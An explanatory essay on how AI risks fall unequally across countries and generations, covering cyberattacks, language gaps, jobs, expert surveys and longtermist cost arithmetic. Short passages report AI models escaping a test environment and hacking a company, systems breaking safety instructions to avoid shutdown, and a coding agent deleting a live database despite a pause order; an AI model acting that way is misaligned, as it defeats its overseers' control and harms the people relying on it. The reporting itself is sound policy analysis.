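# AI Risk Across Countries and Generations: Who Bears It, What Justice Requires, and What International Policy Should Do

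## Who builds frontier AI and who lives with its risks

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They write text and software, analyse data and increasingly carry out long tasks by themselves. Companies in the United States and China build almost all of them. These models could harm people in any country, as well as people not yet born. Philosophers, governments and campaigners disagree about what the builders owe to either group.

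At a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, in November 2026, a questioner asked the country's prime minister, Mia Mottley, about AI agents, which are systems that plan and act with little human supervision. If an agent hacked a bank in Barbados, should the frontier laboratory that made it have to pay? Mottley said yes. She also said yes to a "kill switch" that would let her government cut off access to a laboratory's models in an emergency. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) quotes her as saying, "It has to be a condition of the sale". Such a switch would stop the models Barbados had bought, but not an agent attacking from somewhere else.

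The question was hypothetical but not far-fetched. Four months earlier, OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, had said that models it was testing escaped their test environment and hacked another company (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment*, 2026). In Barbados, however, regulators had found no measurable evidence that AI poses a systemic risk, meaning a danger to the financial system as a whole, though they wanted closer monitoring (Joseph, *AI no immediate threat to financial system, CBB report finds*, 2026).

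Nobody in Barbados would have trained the agent, chosen its safeguards or decided it was ready for use. A bank in New York could also lose money to the agent, but its customers can vote for a government with direct authority over the American company that built it.

### Four kinds of risk

The best-known inventory of AI risks is in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts with an advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. It groups risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and classes loss of human control as a type of malfunction. We treat loss of control as a separate category because much of the argument about future generations depends on it.

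Misuse is the easiest risk to understand. A person sets out to do harm, and AI makes it cheaper or simpler. Criminals use AI for scams, blackmail and fake intimate images. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) describes message campaigns, recorded by the US Federal Bureau of Investigation since April 2025, in which attackers use AI-generated voices to pose as senior officials and gain access to people's accounts. (The conference is a Chinese-led body, and contributors from several continents worked on the study.) AI also finds weak points in software, which helps both attackers and defenders. Biological weapons are among the gravest risks. Several companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out that a model would help a novice make such a weapon. It is hard to say how much the difficulty of getting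 materials and doing the laboratory work still protects everyone, and Bengio and colleagues leave the question open.

A malfunction is an unintended failure, such as when a system invents a fact, writes faulty code or gives bad medical advice. Agents make malfunctions more dangerous because they act before a person has checked their work. In July 2025, an agent on an online coding platform deleted a company's live business database even though the user had told it to pause changes. A failure can also spread through shared suppliers. The World Internet Conference cites a finding by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, that generative AI depends on a few suppliers of chips, cloud services and trained models, with few alternatives. If banks rely on the same supplier for core work, one breakdown can hit many of them at once, so the bank in Barbados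 could suffer without anyone attacking it.

Slow damage to societies builds up over years as people use AI in work, schooling and private life, so it cannot be traced to a single incident. In one experiment with nearly 1,000 secondary-school students, those with an AI tutor that would give them answers did better in mathematics practice, but after the researchers removed the tutor, they scored about 17% lower in examinations than students who had never had it. The evidence on jobs is less clear. Between June 2022 and June 2026, South Korea lost 285,000 jobs among people aged 15 to 29, 268,000 of them in industries where AI can do much of the work. The Bank of Korea, which produced the numbers, could not separate the effect of AI from other changes in hiring. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) reports that employment fell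 by roughly 15% in relative terms among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, while Danish data show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. If that contrast holds up, a country's institutions matter to this kind of harm about as much as the technology does.

Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged, on evidence up to December 2025, that current systems lacked the capabilities for this. That judgement predates the OpenAI case of July 2026, in which a model got around its controls and affected real infrastructure. Anthropic, another American developer, disclosed incidents of its own in the same month, but these are weaker evidence about the models because the company had set up its test environments wrongly and left them a way out. In laboratory tests,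 AI systems have also broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. These cases fall well short of the full scenario, in which no one can recover control at all, but they make it harder to dismiss. The UN panel found that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems do not yet exist.

### Catastrophic and existential risk

Sorting risks by cause does not show how bad the results would be. The World Internet Conference puts the worst outcomes into one category, "catastrophic and existential risks", but separating the two helps for moral purposes.

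A catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on a very large scale, such as a million deaths, that humanity would survive. An existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A worldwide tyranny that used AI to make itself impossible to overthrow would be such a loss, even if it killed few people. Either kind of risk can have more than one cause, and the same cause can lead to either. An engineered disease, for example, might kill a million people or, conceivably, everyone.

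The difference matters because it greatly changes the expected loss of life. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that kills a million people has an expected loss of 1,000 lives. The same chance of extinction has an expected loss of eight million lives, counting only the roughly eight billion people alive today. Including the people who would otherwise have been born over the following centuries makes the number far larger. Two of the main disagreements among moral theories are whether to include them and whether multiplying chances by lives is the right way to think about justice at all.

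The one-in-a-thousand figure is only an illustration. The World Internet Conference calls the likelihood and triggering conditions of such outcomes uncertain, and its evidence comes mainly from tests of what models can do and from expert judgement. The experts who advise governments are still worried. In a United Nations (2026) press release, the UN panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, said that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm, and his co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, called the risks "to our species" too high. Bengio also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, so the panel's agreement with that report is not fully independent.

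### How few countries build it

The UN panel, a group of 40 scientists and other experts set up by the General Assembly in 2025, has compiled the clearest figures on who builds AI. In 2025 the United States held 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, the large chip installations on which companies train and run their models. China held 15%, and all other countries together held 10%. That year, US-based institutions produced 59 notable AI models, institutions in China produced 35, and the rest of the world produced 13.

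Both measures are rough. A list of known clusters misses any that their owners keep secret, and a count of notable models treats a modest model the same as a very large one. The United States leads China by five to one in computing power but by less than two to one in models. The two measures give similar shares for all other countries combined, at about a tenth of the computing power and about an eighth of the models.

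Private companies produced 91% of the notable models of 2025. The United Nations panel notes that firms largely decide internally what training data to use, what safeguards to apply, how dangerous a model must be before they hold it back, and who gets access. A government can regulate these decisions if the firm is within its reach, but most governments have no such firm.

The divide between countries that build frontier AI and countries that only live with its risks is often described as one between rich and poor, but the two match only roughly. China is a leading developer, though its income per person is far below that of the United States or western Europe. Most wealthy countries build little at the frontier, and many lack the technical expertise even to assess the most capable models. In this respect Portugal is closer to Barbados than to the United States. A few places outside the two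 leading countries are home to companies that dominate steps in the chip supply. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. Each has at least 80% of the world market for its step, which gives its home government some leverage over the pace of AI that a Caribbean state does not have.

### Those who decide, those who benefit and those who are exposed

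Any risk involves three roles. Some people decide to take it, some stand to gain from it, and some are exposed to it, meaning that they could be harmed. A person who drives too fast on an empty road fills all three roles, and most of us would leave the decision to the driver. The case is different if a child is standing at the side of the road, because the child is exposed to the risk but gains nothing from it and had no say in it.

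The people who make decisions about frontier AI, those who benefit from it and those exposed to its risks can live in different countries. A laboratory's managers make the decisions, while its shareholders, staff and customers benefit. Many of those customers live outside the two leading countries, since more than a billion people use conversational AI every week. But use is very uneven. Bengio and colleagues put it above half the population in some countries and probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. The people exposed to the risks may live anywhere. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said in July 2026 that most countries "have had no say in decisions that will shape their futures", as L'Orient Today reported.

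Climate change already puts Barbados in this position. *Blueprints for a Greener Tomorrow*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that the country contributes less than 0.01% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions but is dangerously vulnerable to their effects. The comparison with AI holds only in part. A country that emits a great deal may be rich enough, or far enough from the sea, to escape the worst of climate change, but nobody in California or Beijing could escape human extinction caused by AI. Everyone would be equally exposed to that risk, though they would still have an unequal say in the decision and unequal shares of the gains. Exposure to harms such as a hacked bank or a wave of fraud, however, may be very unequal.

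The roles of deciding, benefiting and bearing risk are also divided between generations. People who would be born in 2100 may inherit medicines and wealth that AI helped to create, but they may also inherit a damaged world or never be born at all. They have no say in today's decisions, and their position is in one way weaker than that of Barbadians today, who have a prime minister to speak for them at a summit. Mottley's remedy also works poorly for them, because a company that causes harm now may no longer exist when its victims are born, and after an extinction there would be nobody left to compensate.

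Two branches of moral and political philosophy deal with these gaps. Global justice concerns what people and states owe one another across borders as a matter of right, not charity. A laboratory that paid the Barbadian bank out of kindness could stop whenever it liked, but the bank could demand money it was owed. Intergenerational justice concerns what people alive now owe to those who will live later. A child born in Bridgetown in 2070 will have claims under both, and a policy that serves one set of claims does not necessarily serve the other. Money spent guarding against extinction cannot also protect banks in small countries this year, though some measures, such as better testing of models before release, might help with both.

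Longtermists hold that improving the far future is a key moral priority, and strong longtermists hold that it is the most important one. Western political philosophers who write on justice between generations have more often asked what fairness or rights require each generation to leave the next. In many African, Indigenous, Asian and religious traditions, the living belong to a community that includes ancestors and descendants, and they hold the world in trust for it. Some critics of AI laboratories argue that exposing a country to danger without giving it any say is wrong even if the harm never occurs. Those who put present injustice first reply that AI is hurting people today, and that talk of distant disasters draws attention and money away from them. Many governments start from their own country's development or security, and may fear being left without AI more than AI itself.

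## How exposure to AI risk differs between countries

The same AI-assisted cyberattack could cause a brief disruption in one country and a national emergency in another. Disaster researchers explain such differences by dividing risk into three parts. The hazard is a potentially harmful event and its likelihood. Exposure is the extent to which a country's people or systems are in the hazard's path. Response capacity is a country's ability to detect, withstand and recover from harm.

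Countries that build no frontier AI have little influence over the hazard, because the companies that train the models decide their capabilities and safeguards. These countries have more control over their own exposure and response capacity, but poor countries are short of the money and skilled people that better defences require.

In an example with illustrative numbers, criminals use an AI agent to attack the computer systems that handle public payments in two states, one rich and one poor, each with ten million people. Each state has a 20% chance of a successful attack in any year. In the rich state, nine million people depend on the systems, and engineers restore them in two days. In the poor state, only three million do, since most people still use cash, but the government has to bring in specialists from abroad and the repair takes 20 days. The expected yearly loss is the chance of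 a successful attack multiplied by the number of people exposed and the days they go without payments.

| Illustrative figures | Rich state | Poor state |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard: chance of a successful attack in a year | 20% | 20% |
| Exposure: people who depend on the systems | 9 million | 3 million |
| Response capacity: days needed for repair | 2 | 20 |
| Loss from one attack, in person-days | 18 million | 60 million |
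| Expected loss per year, in person-days | 3.6 million | 12 million |

The poor state has a third of the exposure but more than three times the expected loss. If it moved another three million people onto the same systems and changed nothing else, its expected loss would double to 24 million person-days a year. If it instead stayed at three million people and cut repair time to five days, the loss would fall to 3 million person-days a year, which is lower than the rich state's.

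Measuring losses in dollars changes the ranking. Suppose a day without payments costs each person $100 in the rich state and $5 in the poor one. One attack then costs the rich state $1.8 billion and the poor state $300 million. The poor state still loses a larger share of its economy, 2% of $15 billion compared with 0.36% of $500 billion. Anyone who ranks countries by dollars lost will therefore tend to conclude that AI threatens rich countries most.

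In *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) list weaknesses that make many African countries more vulnerable to AI risk, including fragile democratic institutions, too little computing power and technical skill, dependence on American and Chinese companies for cloud services, and rural populations who have little contact with their government. Fewer people use AI in Africa than elsewhere, but the team thinks the risks there may be more severe, citing a 2024 paper on the Global South by Cecil Abungu and four co-authors. Abungu also helped write the 2025 paper, so the two are not independent. The weaknesses are good reasons to expect worse harm in Africa, but listing them does not measure that harm, and the evidence varies a lot between hazards.

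### Cyberattacks

Criminals already use AI for hacking. In December 2025, hackers used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in a series of attacks on government agencies in Mexico. They stole 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026). Amazon reported in 2026 that attackers had used easily obtained AI tools to break through 600 firewalls in dozens of countries. Rich organisations are targets too. In 2025, a spying group that used Claude tried to break into about 30 organisations, including large technology companies and banks, and succeeded in a few cases. None of this is evidence that poor countries face more attacks than rich ones, and thieves usually have more to gain from rich victims.

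Countries differ more in what happens after an attack. Costa Rica is far from the poorest country, yet a ransomware attack in 2022, in which criminals locked up data and demanded payment, forced its government to declare a national emergency. The World Bank does not attribute that attack to AI, but it reports that AI can cut the time needed to find an unknown flaw and write code to exploit it from days to as little as a few minutes, which leaves defenders much less time.

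High-income countries host more than 500 computer security incident response teams, which trace attacks, contain them and help victims recover. Only six low-income countries have such a team that belongs to the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, the leading international body in the field. Before the Bridgetown summit, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital and emerging technologies, shortened this comparison to 500 teams against six, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

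That comparison uses two different measures. The World Bank counted teams in rich countries, but in poor countries it counted the number of countries with a team in the forum, which leaves out any country whose team had not joined. *Trust by Design* (World Bank, 2026) reports new national teams in Bhutan, Bangladesh, Sierra Leone and the Kyrgyz Republic, so a government with outside help can build this capacity. The gap is still large, since high-income countries have several teams each on average, while most low-income countries have none in the forum.

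Gill added that many countries cannot test models developed elsewhere. Segun and colleagues found a similar problem in Africa, where only 26.8% of the states in their data showed any concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. In 2025 no African country had an AI safety institute, the kind of government body that tests frontier models in Britain and Japan.

Opinion surveys are weaker evidence, because a country can be confident and still badly prepared, but they suggest worry in Mottley's region. In a World Economic Forum survey, nearly one in three respondents doubted that their country could cope with a serious cyber incident, up from one in four the year before. Confidence was particularly low in Latin America and the Caribbean and high in the Middle East and North Africa, according to Computing's *Cyber fraud and geopolitics reshaping global threat landscape, warns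 WEF*.

AI can also strengthen defences, but not everyone gets the best tools at the same time. In April 2026, AI developers and large technology and financial companies began using new models to find flaws in common software before attackers could. The maker of the Firefox browser fixed 423 security bugs that month, up from 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Because the same models could also write working attacks, their developers gave access only to selected organisations.

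The United Nations panel sees this as a sign that AI capabilities are unevenly spread across the world economy. Its account does not show which governments got a head start, because it names no countries and developers gave access to organisations, not states. Some of the protection also spreads across borders, since a Firefox user in Nairobi gets the same repair as one in New York if both install it. But the companies in the group have little reason to check tax software that one ministry in a small country built for its own use. A published repair can also show attackers where the flaw was, so an office that installs updates months late may be in more danger than before.

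### Languages

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but the UN panel found that models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little machine-readable text than in English. The panel gives no rates, and the multilingual comparison it cites dates from 2024, so the size of the gap in today's models is less certain than its direction.

Safeguards may also miss local kinds of crime, such as the panel's example of a scam in East Africa that runs through mobile money and a local language. The World Bank reports that criminals can now cheaply produce convincing phishing messages in local languages to trick people into giving up passwords or money. A model that writes a language well enough to fool someone may still be worse at spotting harmful requests in it.

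AI systems also malfunction more in some languages than in others. Between seven and nine million people in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia speak Tigrinya. Machine translation to or from Tigrinya has changed "smallpox" to "syphilis", and "You have been given intravenous antibiotics" to a statement that the patient had received insecticides. People speak more than 7,000 languages, and even models trained on dozens of them perform well in only a few. The gap between the dominant languages and the rest is not narrowing, according to recent studies cited by the panel.

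Local work can help. One AI health assistant built into a national health app sorted patients at first contact with 93% accuracy, against 85% for a comparable foreign product. The panel estimates that more than 1,000 languages already have enough speakers, data and digital infrastructure for developers to include them properly.

These risks depend more on language than on country or income. Most Barbadians speak English, so they get stronger safeguards than their country's size would suggest. A Tigrinya speaker in London gets weaker safeguards, at least when using Tigrinya.

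We know that some kinds of abuse harm people in the Global South, but not whether they harm them more than people elsewhere. The panel reports an estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 Global South countries have had their images turned into sexual deepfakes (realistic fake pictures or videos). Without a matching estimate for rich countries, we cannot tell where children are most at risk.

### Surveillance, elections and war

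AI makes it cheaper for a government to watch its citizens, track opponents and flood public debate with its own messages. The World Bank expects misuse of AI to do more damage in developing countries because, on average, they have weaker checks on those in power. This risk depends more on courts, a free press and elections than on income, so a rich country without them could be as exposed as a poor one.

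Segun and colleagues report that Ugandan police said facial recognition cameras had helped them track down and arrest more than 836 suspects. Activists objected because of the government's record on human rights. In the Zimbabwean city of Bulawayo, activists feared that the authorities would use new cameras in the same way. These cases show that some governments want to watch people more closely, but they don't show how much frontier models have added to those governments' power, because facial recognition is an older and narrower technology than frontier AI.

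Election interference has reached both rich and poor countries. The UN panel reports that researchers found 82 deepfakes of public figures in 38 countries between July 2023 and July 2024. Romania's Constitutional Court annulled a presidential election over digital interference, though lawyers still dispute the decision and the role of online platforms. In Kenya's 2022 election, according to Segun and colleagues, altered audio clips and automated social media accounts spread false stories that worsened ethnic tensions. A false story about a candidate can do more harm where an election dispute may lead to ethnic violence.

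Segun and colleagues also say that deepfakes and AI-generated hate speech worsened ethnic conflict during the war in Tigray, in northern Ethiopia. Hate speech did spread on social media during that war, but it is harder to know how much of it came from AI, because the fighting largely ended in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. Current models can produce this material far more cheaply, so the case is better evidence of how exposed to AI a country at war can be than of harm AI has already done.

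Evidence on military AI is even scarcer. The General Assembly limited the UN panel to non-military matters, so the panel did not study autonomous weapons, and the Bridgetown summit also left out military uses. Many people live close to wars in which armies may use AI, but the main international assessment of AI risk does not cover their exposure.

### Pandemics

A disease that someone made with AI's help could spread to every country, wherever the person and the model were. The UN panel found that AI is gradually lowering the expertise needed to develop and use dangerous biological agents, but that scientists poorly understand how large this risk is and under what conditions it could lead to a deliberate pandemic. Because the hazard is uncertain for every country, any ranking of countries has to rest on how well they would respond.

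Poor countries generally have fewer hospitals and laboratories per person and less money to buy vaccines when supplies are short. But wealth may not be a reliable guide to how well a country will withstand a pandemic. The United States recorded more COVID-19 deaths than any other country, despite its money, laboratories and early access to vaccines.

A country's exposure also depends on public trust. Segun and colleagues point to the Ebola outbreaks of 2018 and 2020 in the Democratic Republic of Congo, where people who believed false stories refused treatment or attacked health workers. If AI makes such stories easier to produce and more persuasive, a country could lose some of its capacity to respond to outbreaks even if it keeps all its doctors. This is a prediction, because the attacks in Congo came before today's models. The same risk applies to any country where many people distrust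 their government or its health advice.

### Data work, minerals and electricity

Making AI causes some harm before anyone uses it. People have to label data for models, for example by marking the cars in a photograph, and chips require minerals mined in developing countries. Labelling brings wages as well as risks, and the World Bank cites it as an example of the new work that AI creates. Whether it is good work depends on pay, hours and what workers have to look at. The UN panel says the whole supply chain, from mining to data labelling to the disposal of old hardware, needs more research. Claims that AI companies exploit these workers may well be true in some places, but the panel offers no comparison between countries that could show they are true in general.

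Data centres use a lot of electricity, and many developing countries already have too little. The World Bank warns that data centre operators may secure their own supply through exclusive contracts with governments, while residents face more power cuts and higher bills. A badly designed contract could do real damage in sub-Saharan Africa, where almost a third of rural schools lack reliable electricity.

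Most AI computing power is currently in the United States, so much of the local strain on electricity and water probably falls on Americans. But they are also more likely than people elsewhere to share in the profits, taxes and services. The UN panel says the environmental and social harms fall disproportionately on the Global South, but also that companies and governments have no standard way to measure and report AI's environmental effects. The size of the imbalance is therefore uncertain.

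### Jobs

Automation is the clearest exception to the pattern that poor countries are worse placed. In high-income countries, 14.2% of existing jobs are at risk of automation by generative AI, compared with 4.5% in low- and middle-income countries, according to the World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026). The main reason is that generative AI is better at office tasks than at physical work such as farming, building or cooking, which employs a larger share of workers in poorer countries.

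The possible gains from AI differ much less between countries than the automation risk does. The World Bank expects AI to make workers meaningfully more productive in 18.7% of jobs in high-income countries and 16.2% in developing ones, which is part of its case for adopting AI quickly. Taken at face value, these figures mean that poorer countries have nearly the same potential gains with less than a third of the automation risk.

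A job "at risk" is one that AI could largely do, but employers may keep the worker anyway. Some countries and cities also depend more on exposed work than the averages show. Call centres, data entry and transcription have given many people in developing countries their first job in the world economy, and AI is good at all three. The World Bank finds that generative AI is already changing jobs in South Asia, especially at firms with close ties to foreign customers. The 4.5% could also rise if cheap, capable robots let AI take over physical work.

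So far, though, the evidence fits the forecast. The World Bank found that ChatGPT displaced far more jobs in high-income countries than in low- and middle-income ones, and that employment in developing countries has grown in the sectors most exposed to AI. But developing countries are still less able to respond to job losses. Few workers there have social insurance, so losing a job can quickly mean losing the money for food or school fees. Each lost job may therefore do more harm in a poor country, even if rich countries lose more jobs.

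Lechuga López and Lara (2026) argue in *The Invisibility Hypothesis* that exclusion is a more immediate danger than job loss for many people in the Global South, so job loss may also be the wrong measure of their exposure. As banks, insurers and governments hand more decisions to AI, they will favour people with digital records that a machine can check. A street trader who deals in cash has few such records. If an AI system refuses her a loan, her business stays small and leaves even fewer records, so the next system is more likely to refuse her too. Her chance of earning a living from her work keeps shrinking, even though no machine has taken it over.

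Lechuga López and Lara's argument is plausible, but they offer no new data for it. The World Bank describes how AI can help lenders reach people whom banks had ignored, but it also reports shortcomings in algorithms that used mobile phone data in Bangladesh to identify who was poor enough to need assistance. Lechuga López and Lara fear this kind of mistake. A fair test would compare how often lenders turn down people in informal work before and after those lenders start using AI.

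Such tests are rare because most research happens elsewhere. The UN panel found that evidence on AI's effects is concentrated in high-income, English-speaking settings, and that economists mostly study large firms and formal jobs in advanced economies. Policies based on this research may not suit the places where two-thirds of the world's workers live. The problem affects every hazard described above, since a harm in Ohio can look more serious than one in Chad simply because researchers have measured the one in Ohio.

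### Extinction and lesser catastrophes

Human extinction would affect every country, however good its response capacity. Only prevention could help, and countries have very unequal power to prevent it. A government that could stop or slow the training of a dangerous model has some control over the risk, while one that could only ask others to do so has almost none.

A catastrophe that humanity survived would probably spare some countries and ruin others. An attack on power grids might kill few people where hospitals have good generators and many where they do not. The same million deaths could be spread thinly across the world or fall mostly on one small country. Poor countries can reasonably say that they would suffer more than rich ones from a catastrophe short of extinction, though not from extinction itself.

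Existential disasters that people survived could also affect countries very unequally. In the worst future that Lechuga López and Lara imagine, a few regions or individuals control highly capable AI and no longer need anyone else's labour, markets or political support. Most people in the Global South would still be alive but would have almost no influence over the future. The scenario is speculative, and they think a future closer to today's inequality, but deeper, is more likely. Still, it shows that existential risks other than extinction may not affect everyone equally, as extinction would.

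### Those most responsible and those most vulnerable

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in 37 countries about 24 AI risks, including who is vulnerable to them and who should address them. The survey ran from September to November 2025 and used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. Of these experts, 214 completed all three rounds. Experts rated the severity of only the risks they knew about, so each risk received between 34 and 163 ratings.

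For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Assuming companies and governments carried on as usual, the average estimated chance of a catastrophic outcome was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. It was highest for dangerous AI capabilities, at 21.5%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks, at 21.0%. Assuming practical, affordable safety measures, both estimates fell to about 12%, but none of the 24 fell below 5%.

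These percentages look more alarming than they should, partly because the researchers defined a catastrophe broadly, as $100 billion in financial losses, more than a million deaths, or very severe damage to democracy or rights. Specialists in a danger may also overestimate it, and people who worry about AI may be more likely to answer a survey about its risks. Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower estimates, from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but for disasters with 800 million deaths, so the two sets are not directly comparable.

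The money threshold also makes harm to small countries harder to see. Barbados produces well under $10 billion a year, so it could lose its whole annual output several times over without reaching $100 billion. Losses in a bad month on the American stock market could easily exceed that. The other thresholds reduce the problem, but one of them, a million deaths, is more than three times the population of Barbados.

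The experts agreed more about who is in danger. They rated AI users and members of the public affected by AI as highly or extremely vulnerable to almost all the risks, based on both how exposed each group is and how badly it would suffer. They gave the public only minimal to moderate responsibility for dealing with most risks, and put the main responsibility on developers of general-purpose AI and on governments, regulators and standards bodies. Saeri and colleagues see a moral hazard here, because the people best able to prevent harm have too little reason to do so when others would suffer most of it.

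This gap is between kinds of people and organisations, and the study did not compare countries. Its category of governments and regulators includes both the United States, which has direct authority over OpenAI, and Barbados, which does not. A gap between countries is a reasonable inference, because the main developers are in the United States and China while the people affected are everywhere. However, 79% of the experts came from Europe or North America, and a panel with more members from Africa or South Asia might have ranked the risks differently.

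Saeri and colleagues think better evidence could settle much of the remaining disagreement about who is vulnerable, but that disagreement about responsibility is mostly about values. For example, the experts differed over how much responsibility falls on a company that supplies computing power when AI agents running on it cause harm together. More data about the harm would not settle that, because people who agree on the facts can still disagree about how responsible a distant contributor is.

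## The view that the long-term future comes first

Most people who take global justice seriously think that a life in Barbados matters as much as a life in New York. Longtermists apply the same idea to time and hold that a life in the year 3000 matters as much as a life today. Far more people may live in the future than are alive now, but none of them will if humanity dies out. Strong longtermists conclude that effects on the far future should settle our most important choices. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) suggests that the far future begins about 100 years from now.

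### The argument and its arithmetic

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war. Survivors of the first war could rebuild, and humanity might go on for a very long time.

Suppose a policy cuts the risk of extinction by one percentage point. If we count only people now alive, it saves 80 million lives in expectation. Greaves and MacAskill also count people who may be born later, and their most cautious estimate is 100 trillion people. That assumes ten billion people in each century for a million years, roughly how long a typical mammal species lasts. On that estimate, the same policy saves a trillion lives in expectation, 12,500 times as many. Their main estimate of the future population is ten billion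 times larger again, because they give some weight to the possibility that people will settle other planets or that conscious digital minds will exist.

This arithmetic holds only if it is a loss when a possible person never lives. Many philosophers think it is not, because someone who never exists misses nothing. Greaves and MacAskill accept that the case for preventing extinction may depend on this disputed point, but they give a second argument, which concerns AI. A dictator with an AI police force and army, or an AI system acting for itself, could take permanent control of a large population. Preventing that would make the future better for whoever lives in it, even if we have no reason to bring more people into existence. They also give future wellbeing full weight, and concede that even a modest discount rate on wellbeing, applied just because it comes later, would defeat their argument.

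### Speed, safety and where the money goes

Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) argued that every year of delay in settling space prevents an enormous number of possible happy lives, but that safety still matters far more than speed. If humanity has a million years ahead of it, lowering extinction risk by one percentage point is worth as much as avoiding 10,000 years of delay. Bostrom later proposed a rule of thumb called "maxipok", which Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* explains as maximising the chance of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe.

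A longtermist would therefore accept a ten-year wait for more powerful AI if it made extinction even slightly less likely overall. Waiting would do harm if AI could have prevented some other disaster in the meantime, such as an engineered pandemic. Longtermists also rank AI risks differently from most governments. AI fraud may ruin thousands of people, but for a strong longtermist it matters mainly if it makes a permanent disaster more likely.

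Greaves and MacAskill start with bednets that protect people from malaria, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They compare this with their estimate of how many lives $100 would save, on average, if spent on reducing the risk of extinction or a comparable disaster.

| Estimated number of future people | Asteroid detection | Pandemic prevention | AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
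| 100 trillion (cautious) | 0.00003 | 0.02 | 100 |
| 1 million trillion (low) | 0.3 | 200 | 1 million |
| 1 trillion trillion (main) | 300,000 | 200 million | 1 trillion |

On the cautious population estimate, only AI safety does better than bednets. The AI figures assume that the chance of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction is 0.1% over the coming century, and that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would prevent one in a hundred such catastrophes. Greaves and MacAskill think both assumptions are conservative, but they say there is no hard quantitative evidence on how much good AI safety spending does. So on that estimate, the case for putting the far future first depends on the cause with the weakest evidence.

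If the figures are right, money should go wherever it most reduces existential risk. A safety team in San Francisco or Beijing would usually be a better use of it than a cyber response team in Bridgetown. Greaves and MacAskill similarly argue that a graduate would do more good as an AI safety researcher than as a development economist. Critics reply that this neglects the poor. Longtermists don't object in principle to funding poor countries, and they might pay for a disease laboratory in Sierra Leone if an outbreak there could threaten everyone. But they would fund it because it was useful to humanity and would move the money if they found a better use elsewhere, so Sierra Leone would have no claim to it as a matter of justice.

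### Why the future has to become safer

The large numbers depend on humanity lasting a very long time, yet many longtermists think humanity is in great danger now. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within 100 years at about one in six, and the chance of one from unaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with ours) at one in ten. Intergenerational Justice Review's *Existential and unknown risks for future generations* (2022) reprints his estimates, which are personal judgements. If every century were as dangerous as Ord thinks this one is, humanity could expect to survive only five more centuries, far fewer than the 10,000 that the cautious population estimate assumes.

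The philosopher David Thorstad works out what follows in *High risk, low reward*. He is a critic of longtermism who edited *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), a collection by supporters and opponents, with Greaves and Jacob Barrett. He begins with a simple model, which he credits to Ord. Each century that humanity survives is worth the same amount, *v*, and each carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. The chance of surviving this century is 1 − *r*, the chance of surviving this one and the next is (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

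*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

With a risk of 20% per century, the whole future is worth only four centuries. With a risk of 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose we cut this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leave later risks alone. The chance of surviving the century rises by *f* × *r*. If humanity does survive, it gains this century, worth *v*, and the expected value of everything afterwards, *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. Together these come to *v*/*r*. Multiplying the extra chance of survival by what survival is worth gives

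*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

The risk *r* cancels out. If the risk is 20%, cutting it by a tenth raises the chance of survival by two percentage points. Survival is worth five centuries, so the gain is a tenth of a century. If the risk is 0.2%, the same cut raises the chance by only 0.02 points, but survival is worth 500 centuries, so the gain is the same. Even removing this century's risk completely would be worth only one century.

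Suppose each century holds ten billion lives and AI is the only danger, with a constant risk of 0.1% per century. Under Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions about what money can achieve, $100 spent on AI safety would save ten lives. That is a tenth of their cautious figure but still 400 times as many as the same money would save through bednets. If the total risk from all causes were 20% per century and the money bought the same small reduction in risk, $100 would save 0.05 lives, only twice as many as bednets. A modest error in the guess about what safety spending achieves could then make bednets the better use of the money.

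Thorstad also tests more generous versions of the model. If each century is worth more than the last, cutting risk is worth more too, but the largest gains appear only when risk is already low. If we could cut risk from 20% to 18% in every future century, the gain would be only five-ninths of the value of one century.

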